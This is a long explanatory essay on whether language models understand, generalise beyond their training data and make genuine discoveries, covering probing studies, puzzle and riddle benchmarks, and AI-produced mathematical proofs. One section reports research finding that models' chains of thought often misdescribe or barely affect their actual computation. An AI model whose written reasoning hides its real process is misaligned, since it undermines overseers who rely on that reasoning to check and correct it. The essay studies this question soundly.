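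This applies only to the model trained on random walks. In the two models trained on efficient routes, the same probe reliably identified only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, so the original conclusion still holds for them. One of those two was the same size as the random-walk model and was trained on 31 million rides, which suggests that the kind of data made the difference. The pattern was the same in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random legal games passed their tests, but one failed after training on championship games, which, like efficient routes, rarely show what happens after a mistake.

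This concern applies to language models, because much of what people publish is finished work with the mistakes removed. Reinforcement learning may help, since a model's own attempts lead it into situations that such work rarely shows. An employer has to plan for a model's errors whether the model has learned an inaccurate picture of the world or has only lost track of where it is in a task.

### Three tiers of understanding

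Beckmann and Queloz try to bring results like these into one account. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers.

- **Conceptual understanding** links the many appearances of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this for the bridge's names, descriptions and pictures.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** links features into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco. It can also keep track of facts as they change, as the Othello network does with its board.
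- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them, as the modular addition network did.

They find mechanisms of all three kinds in trained networks, alongside cruder ones. They call a language model a "motley mix" because it stores some text word for word, follows some shallow shortcuts and runs some general procedures, often all at once on the same question. When Claude completed a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway responded to the word "sport" and made sports in general more likely as answers, while another responded to the name and made basketball more likely.

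In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues found a way to separate a model's memorization from its more general abilities. They removed the parts of the model that matter for only a few inputs and kept those that matter for many. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. A model that only recalled its training data should not have kept these abilities while losing so much of its recall.

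The mixture also explains some odd failures. Beckmann and Queloz cite experiments on syllogisms in which one circuit in a model followed the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements sounded sometimes overrode it. The model did worse on a valid argument about apples being institutions than on an equally valid one about apples being fruit. People make this mistake too. Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better at noticing and overriding a shortcut, and that a model's record of right answers is therefore a weaker reason to trust it than a person's.

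Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness or an intention to communicate will not apply the word to a network. They can still distinguish between stored answers, shortcuts and rules, because each leads to different expectations about new cases. A stored answer fails as soon as the question changes, a shortcut fails when its cue is misleading, and a rule keeps working for as long as it holds.

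### Why predicting one token can produce a coherent page

None of this explains why training on the next token should produce text that stays coherent over a whole page. Cao and Vempala (2025) proved a theorem that partly explains it in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*.

Suppose a checker reads a passage and the next *k* tokens and flags a particular fault, such as a wrong step in a calculation. If it flags the model's text more often than real text, we can use it to improve the model. We multiply the probability of each continuation it would flag by *e*⁻ᵃ, where *a* is the difference between the two rates, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Cao and Vempala prove that a correction of this kind, applied to suitably chosen blocks of text, lowers the average loss per token by at least *a*²/4*k*.

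The theorem uses this argument in reverse. If a somewhat larger model can't reduce the loss by that much, there was no correction to make, so no such checker can tell the model's text from real text. Getting the loss low enough therefore removes every fault that a checker of limited size could detect within *k* tokens, however long the document is, even if nobody has built the checker or thought of the fault.

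The proof covers recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, but not transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a model of a given size, which real training doesn't guarantee. For a fault that shows up in an extra one in ten passages of 100 tokens, *a* is 0.1 and *k* is 100, so the threshold is a guaranteed improvement of only 0.000025 per token.

The required model size grows moderately with *k*, but the bound on the model's running time grows exponentially. Cao and Vempala illustrate why this matters with a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone who chose the primes first and multiplied them can easily write this text, and the answer is easy to check. But a model that has to continue the text must find the factors, and for large enough numbers no model of practical size is likely to do so. The theorem avoids this difficulty by allowing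 enough time to try every possible continuation.

So the proof doesn't show that any existing model is coherent. It also doesn't show that a model's output is true, because a model that matches its training text will match the errors in it. But faults that take many tokens to appear also raise the loss on single tokens, so training can remove them. The proof therefore refutes the common argument that a system trained to look one token ahead can only ever be good at one token.

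### From small networks to the largest models

The modular addition network had one layer, and the Othello network had about 25 million parameters. Both performed closed tasks with exact rules, where researchers knew in advance what to look for, but ordinary text has no complete list of what a network might represent for researchers to check against.

Some of the results carry over to larger models. According to work that Beckmann and Queloz cite, language models also use circles of several frequencies to add ordinary numbers. Garg compared published probes of larger models with the same kind of baseline and found that several beat it. Probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is bigger or smaller could judge whether Spanish–English translations were correct with 97 per cent accuracy. A program that used only the wording scored 49 per cent, about the same as guessing. Probes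 can also predict a place's location from Llama-2's activations much more accurately than is possible from its name alone.

Other claims about large models did badly when compared with simpler methods. Within New York City, the spelling of a place's name predicted its location about as well as Llama-2's activations did. Probes that seemed to detect a user's age, gender or education did no better than a program that counted short runs of words in the conversation.

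Size alone doesn't determine which mechanism a model uses, either. In Ma and Rui's experiment, information about the coming rhyme was clearer in larger models. Yet a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters used that information at the line break, while a Llama model with 70 billion did not.

The small networks prove that training on prediction can produce general mechanisms. They don't show how much of what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 does depends on such mechanisms, because those models are far larger and reinforcement learning has changed them in ways that have no counterpart in the small networks. For most of the larger models' abilities, the practical way to test for general mechanisms is still to pose problems whose answers can't have been in the training data.

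## Whether models reason beyond the examples they were trained on

A spam filter generalises when it catches a message it has never seen, but that message usually resembles the spam it learned from. Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder because the system has to handle a kind of case absent from its training data. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) counts reasoning as out-of-distribution only when both the problem and the way of breaking it into steps are new to the model. If language models can only match patterns, they should fail when both are new.

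It is difficult to test whether models reason beyond their training examples because companies keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether a question or a close variant was in it. Even with the data, nobody has a good way to measure how different a problem is from the examples, and a model might reach the answer using memorised pieces. Exam scores are especially hard to interpret. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse. They suspect that the 2024 questions had got into the training data.

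Researchers therefore create their own test problems. They can enlarge a known puzzle, change a familiar question so that its usual answer is wrong, or generate problems at random.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

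Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As the models approached that point, their chains of thought became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. The researchers think the web may contain few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. Of their results, this difference between the two puzzles best fits the pattern-matching account.

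Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the results as further proof that reasoning models can't reliably reason beyond their training data. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment. Apple's researchers had counted models as failing River Crossing with six or more pairs, but those puzzles have no solution when the boat holds only three. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, and cited one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Several models wrote a correct program when he asked for one that would print the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. However, he ran few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall.

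Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lawsen was right about River Crossing, since the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four when it was given only solvable puzzles. With a boat that size, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others over. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. But the length of the answer didn't fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, because the model still began to fail at about 8 disks when asked for only a few moves at a time. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, similarly found that letting a model make one move at a time and see the result did not delay the collapse.

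Newer models fail at higher levels of difficulty than older ones. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of all cases and Gemini 3 Pro over 70 per cent, and both did well on River Crossing. But skill at one puzzle didn't carry over to others. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level of difficulty but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth.

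Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern-matching because they expect real reasoning to degrade gradually. But by their own formula for compounding errors, a solver that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right, whatever its method, will complete the Tower of Hanoi 77 per cent of the time with 8 disks, 36 per cent with 10 and 2 per cent with 12. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however, because in Apple's experiment Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before the fiftieth with 12.

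In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes Apple's results to a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and says that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He may be right, but OpenAI sells those models, and there appears to be no published retest of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model.

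### A test with random formulas

Koplow and colleagues tested more recent models on a different task. They generated random formulas made of many terms. Each term depends on three of twelve bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1) and its own switch, and the formula's output is 1 if an odd number of terms are active. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of inputs and outputs, and must name the three bits in the next term. To do this, it has to work out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel that out. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. Because the formulas are random, the answers are very unlikely to be in any training data.

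| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Pure recall can't explain the first row, because nobody had published these formulas. In the other rows, the models almost always succeeded when they could write and run a program and almost always failed when they couldn't. With 127 known terms, there are about 4,000 combinations of term and row to check, and a few mistakes can make the answer wrong. When Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models keep a program that had just worked but stopped them from running it on the next step, the models' accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

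So the models could find a general method for a new problem but, like most people, couldn't carry it out by hand thousands of times without error. The result counts against Bubeck's optimism about models working alone, since OpenAI's Sol 5.6 is newer than GPT-5.5. It matters less for agents, which can usually run code.

### Riddles and shortcuts

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered familiar problems. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no trick. The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each question ten times. A hundred people answered six questions each.

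| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

In 91 per cent of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. Memorisation seems to be a large part of the reason. Given the first 40 per cent of each original riddle, some models completed up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

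This is good evidence of pattern-matching, but only for models that answer immediately. Fascendini and colleagues left reasoning off for all nine models and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, which gave the models little room to work anything out first. The results therefore don't show how the same models would do with reasoning on, and the study predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. The models also varied a lot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 per cent right overall and usually detected when the trick was missing.

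A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are based on simple concepts such as "inside" or "above". Suppose the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and those objects happen to be red in every example. A solver could match the examples by removing red objects, without grasping the concept.

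Mitchell's group found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 could score very well on these puzzles while relying on "surface-level 'shortcuts'", as quoted in Quanta Magazine. A high score on a test of abstraction is therefore weaker evidence of abstraction than it seems. But o3 dates from 2025, and current models may not rely on shortcuts to the same extent. *ConceptARC at Scale*, published in November 2026, revisits the question for reasoning models.

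### What chains of thought show

A chain of thought, which looks like a record of how a model reached its answer, might misdescribe the computation or have no effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that found signs of both.

- In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A model trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote invalid steps on the way to a correct solution.
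- In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain. Dots say nothing about the problem, so the benefit must have come from the extra computation that the additional tokens made possible.
- In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps written by open-source reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. Cutting half of the steps barely hurt performance.

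A doctor or auditor therefore can't check a model's conclusion just by reading its chain of thought. Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and New York University, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write chains of thought that reflect their actual reasoning, since it mainly rewards the answer.

The content of a chain may still matter. If 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in the experiments had little effect, the others had more, and a student's rough work also contains lines the student could have skipped. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that findings from smaller, open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

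Models get clearly better results when they write out steps, whatever the text means. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could connect long series of simple facts, such as A leads to B and B leads to C. On large problems, the reasoning models GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 1 per cent of answers wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, which the paper tested as a non-reasoning model, got about 22 per cent wrong, and DeepSeek-V3 did far worse.

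### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern-matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern-matching. Training data includes vast numbers of worked solutions, and the text a model writes makes it more likely to produce something similar to them. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. On this view, models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming because developers can check answers there. Models fail when a problem needs more steps than their training prepared them for.

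Bubeck takes the opposite view. Discussing the OpenAI model that solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026, he told Quanta Magazine that it was "reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so it is weak evidence about how the original model worked. In the riddle experiment, people and models with reasoning turned off made opposite mistakes, which is also evidence against a close likeness between those models and people, though a system can reason well without reasoning as people do.

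Kambhampati's hypothesis explains the dots and the irrelevant chains better than Bubeck's does. It explains Koplow and colleagues' random formulas less easily, because there was no similar solution to retrieve. If a model can retrieve each step separately and put the steps together in a new order, the hypothesis could explain the formulas too, but the two views would then be much less opposed.

### A spectrum from patterns to steps

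*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, October 2026) argues that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of one spectrum. A model's place on it depends on how much of the preceding text it needs to choose the next token. A model that needs only the last few tokens can learn small steps and reuse them, while one that needs the whole text has to rely on that text's overall resemblance to its training examples.

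One of their examples is an equation:

−4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122

−4(2*x* + 13) = −132

2*x* + 13 = 33

2*x* = 20

*x* = 10

If the third line of a worked solution is 2*x* + 13 = 33, the first two lines are no longer needed, because the third contains everything required to continue. Many other equations lead to the same line, and the next step is always the same. A model that has learned enough of these steps can therefore solve equations it has never seen.

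Nadgir and colleagues represent the possible solutions as a network in which each point is a run of *c* tokens and each arrow adds one token. A complete solution is a path through the network, and there can be far more paths than arrows. For example, if solutions pass through ten stages with five possible equations at each, and any equation can lead to any equation at the next stage, there are 9 × 25 = 225 single steps but 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, complete solutions.

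A sample of training solutions covers a solution if every step of that solution appears somewhere in the sample. If the sample is random, the average number of training solutions needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all solutions is provably at most the number of steps divided by ε. With 225 steps, a model would need to see at most 225/0.05 = 4,500 solutions on average to cover 95 per cent of the 9.8 million, or about one in 2,200. In tests on artificial networks, transformers learned to produce over 95 per cent of the paths after training on as few as one in 100 billion.

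Nadgir and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations in different ways. It was right 56 per cent of the time when it gave only the answer, 59 per cent when it listed operations such as "subtract 10 from both sides" without the resulting equations, and 97 per cent when it also wrote out the new equation after every operation. This weakens one of Kambhampati's arguments, that describing the steps before giving a solution is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

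The experiment also helps explain why studies of chains of thought disagree. For the model that listed only operations, 17 per cent of correct answers followed incorrect steps, so its text did not reliably show how it reached them. The model that wrote every equation never reached a correct answer through incorrect steps unless the researchers interfered. When they inserted an equation from a different problem, the model usually went on to solve that problem instead. Whether a chain determines the answer therefore depends on what kind of text the model learned to write.

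Extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a second task, models answered questions about where characters in a story thought an object was. A model that kept track of every character's beliefs was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for one that wrote almost as much but described only the change at each step.

Step-by-step reasoning also had drawbacks. When Nadgir and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the operations with random ones, the model that wrote every equation got 190 problems right, while the one that listed only operations got 428. A model that depends on the last line it wrote will carry forward any mistake in that line. The model could combine familiar steps in new ways, but its accuracy fell once problems needed more than 12 operations, the most in the training data.

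Larger models work in a similar way, at least partly. Nadgir and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B, an open model, to the question and the last 70 tokens of its own reasoning. It kept 75 per cent of its usual accuracy on school arithmetic problems, although its full solutions ran to about 1,000 tokens. Given 70 random tokens from its earlier reasoning instead, it got nothing right, so the content of the recent text mattered a great deal for this model.

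If Nadgir and colleagues are right, each step can be a learned pattern even when the solution as a whole is new. A model should then have most trouble with problems that need a step it hasn't learned, or where no short summary contains everything needed to continue. They accept that many tasks probably can't be broken up this way.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning could teach a model new ways to reason, or make it better at using what it already knows. Shojaee and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. On an older set of mathematics problems, ordinary models given several attempts did about as well as reasoning models that used the same total number of tokens. But the reasoning models did better on newer competition problems and medium-sized puzzles.

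*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) examined the internal representations of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters as they learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. The trained models chose the best move 27 to 76 per cent of the time, up from at most 8 per cent before training. But training mainly strengthened their representations of facts that were easy to read from the prompt, such as how far the game had gone. Their representations of concepts such as a fork, where a player threatens to win in two ways at once, remained weak. The best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a board, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57 per cent of the time.

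These models learned to play well without learning much about the game. But they were tiny, and in one version of the experiment they were trained on 80 per cent of all possible positions, so they may have needed little strategy to play well.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to update lists and other data structures. Some models practised single operations, such as inserting 4 into the list 1, 2, 3. Others practised sequences of operations, in which each result feeds into the next operation. The models that practised sequences improved at both kinds of task, but those that practised single operations did not reliably improve at sequences.

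He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with training on worked examples. Both methods worked on problems as long as those in training. On longer problems, the model trained on worked examples got much worse, while the one trained by reinforcement learning declined less. But when a task had separate branches whose results the model had to combine at the end, its accuracy still dropped sharply as problems grew, even after practice on whole tasks.

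This fits Nadgir and colleagues' results, since their models also learned from complete solutions. Being able to do each step isn't enough if a model has never been trained to carry a result from one step to the next. To make a model reliable on a long job, developers may therefore have to build and score practice versions of the whole job, which is much more expensive than training it on the separate parts.

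## Whether recombining patterns can produce new knowledge

Nadgir and colleagues' equations show how a model that has learned a few hundred single steps could combine them into millions of solutions it has never seen. But none of those solutions would surprise a schoolteacher, and people who say AI only recombines patterns usually mean that it can't discover anything people didn't already know.

An output can be new in the weak sense that nobody copied it from the training data. Even a program that picks words at random can manage that. An output can also be new because no small edit of known work would produce it, unlike a worked example with different numbers. Or it can be new because nobody in the world knew it, but multiplying two random 50-digit numbers will almost certainly achieve that too. The interesting cases are answers that skilled people had sought for years without finding,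 because their failure is good evidence that no small edit would have been enough.

Mathematics is a good place to look for such cases because a proof is correct or incorrect however its author found it. A fully formal proof applies fixed rules to axioms and earlier theorems, so every new theorem recombines existing material, which weakens the argument from recombination. The hard part is choosing the combination. With 1,000 known techniques, there are about 166 million ways to choose three and 8 trillion ways to choose five, and nearly all of them are useless.

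### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. On a grid with spacing 1, each point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1 gives about 8*n* pairs. With better choices of distance, Erdős reached *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In 1984 three mathematicians proved an upper limit of about *n*^(4/3), and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that neither bound had otherwise improved much.

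In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to OpenAI (2026), its proof constructs arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor *n*^0.014 reaches 10 only at around 10⁷¹ points, but for large enough *n* it exceeds the corresponding factor for the square grid.

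The model started from Erdős's idea. The points of his grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used advanced tools from number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew those tools well, but their use in plane geometry was very surprising.

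A sceptic could fairly describe the outline as a substitution into an 80-year-old argument, but it was hardly a small edit. Noga Alon, a leading expert in combinatorial geometry, believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. The result also contradicts Market Monetarist's claim that a model's output must resemble an average of its training data. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture and some partial results supported it, so an average of what people had written would have favoured it.

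OpenAI's staff tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems they had chosen, including this one, so this success was selected from a larger number of tries. The model was a general-purpose one, without an added system to search through proof strategies, and Quanta Magazine describes it as solving the problem "in one shot". Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Mathematician Daniel Litt called the result the first an AI had produced autonomously "that I find exciting in itself", as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

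### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that much of the approach already existed. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had found a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions so that the total blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But combining the solutions also combined the forces behind them, and the resulting force lacked the smoothness that the prize problem requires. Scientific American also credits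 them with the approach the AI used.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found the proof. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to find a blow-up. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours by finding a blow-up of the Euler equations without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used an AI coding tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

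So people steered this result much more than the first one. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

Credit is also in dispute. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had proved several related results, including blow-up of the Euler equations under a smooth force. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI started its project after hearing rumours about their work, and Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to that work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor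 its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

This matters for novelty because unpublished results in users' drafts could still influence a model. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the prize problem, so even if their drafts helped, OpenAI's agents still had to produce a proof that nobody had.

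### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In the late 2000s Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. They showed that it could not if a conjecture about polynomials was true.

The conjecture concerns a polynomial whose inputs are bits and whose value stays between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

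*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many bits there are. Here *v* is the variance of the polynomial's value, and *d* is the polynomial's degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term.

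If a quantum computer looks at its input *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value into the polynomial, and repeating this until the polynomial's value hardly varies. If there is always an influential bit, the ordinary computer needs to read few bits.

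A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, and the proof assistant Lean verified it. The proof builds on earlier ideas by several mathematicians. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August wrote to PSI that it brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way", and they have since written an exposition of it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, trusts the proof because of the Lean certificate and because experts have understood it. He doesn't know how much PSI's system added to the Anthropic model.

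This result confirmed what the people who posed the problem believed, unlike the unit distance result. Aaronson also thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

### Unreliable proposers and reliable checkers

Language models still make many mistakes, as the experiments with puzzles and riddles showed. But a system that is usually wrong can make discoveries reliably if something else catches its errors.

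Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is correct, and it makes 5,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. On average, 5 proofs will be correct and 4,995 wrong, so the value of the attempts depends on how well a checker can tell them apart. The figures in the table apply to a checker that accepts every correct proof.

| Wrong proofs the checker accepts | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
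|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| All | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |

Even with a checker that catches 99 per cent of errors, ten out of eleven accepted proofs here would be wrong. Lean comes close to the first row, although people still have to make sure that the statement it checked is the one mathematicians meant.

Checking parts of a proof helps even more. If a proof has ten parts and the model gets each one right one time in ten, one complete attempt in 10 billion will succeed on average. If the system can check each part separately and keep the correct ones, it needs an average of 100 attempts at single parts.

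The search depends on the quality of the model's guesses, because a checker can only test the attempts it is given. If one attempt in a trillion were correct instead of one in 1,000, those 5,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. A program that strung symbols together at random would be correct far less often than that. So the model must have learned something from existing mathematics that makes its guesses good enough for the search to succeed.

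Not every case needs a checker like Lean, either. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance model worked without Lean. People checked the proof only after the model had finished it.

### Remix, retrieval or invention

Bender and colleagues (2021) described a language model as stitching together pieces of its training text. By that description, these proofs would be remixes of what mathematicians had already written. This is partly right, since the unit distance and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs both combine known tools, as most human proofs do. But if a remix can settle a question that experts had failed to answer for decades, we can't assume that remixes will have only small effects.

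Some of the AI proofs also seem to contain new parts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). She suspects there may be a more natural proof.

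Kambhampati thinks that models perform approximate retrieval, but he doesn't deny their results. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine when asked about the unit distance proof. He and Melanie Mitchell point out that ordinary software often guides models and checks their output. This description fits the Navier–Stokes and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs fairly well.

His hypothesis is harder to reconcile with answers that experts didn't expect. By late November AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had settled how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. The best possible methods for *n*-by-*n* matrices take roughly *n*^ω steps, and ω turns out to be exactly 9/4. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that many computer scientists had been extremely confident that ω was 2. Aaronson had doubted this, but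 he never expected that proving ω is above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. A model could have retrieved the ingredients of such a proof, but not its conclusion. Retrieval may still describe well how the model works, but it doesn't much limit what the model can find.

The number theorist Arul Shankar takes the opposite view from Kambhampati. He says the unit distance paper shows models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". The results refute the claim that a system trained on existing text can't discover anything new. They are weaker evidence that the models reason as people do, because a very different process could also produce a correct proof.

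### Solving problems and understanding them

Many mathematicians accept that AI can solve major problems but deny that this is the point of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other Fields Medalists. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful because a solution usually brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy that process. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) similarly argues that what machines now produce was always the "residue" of mathematical work, not its product.

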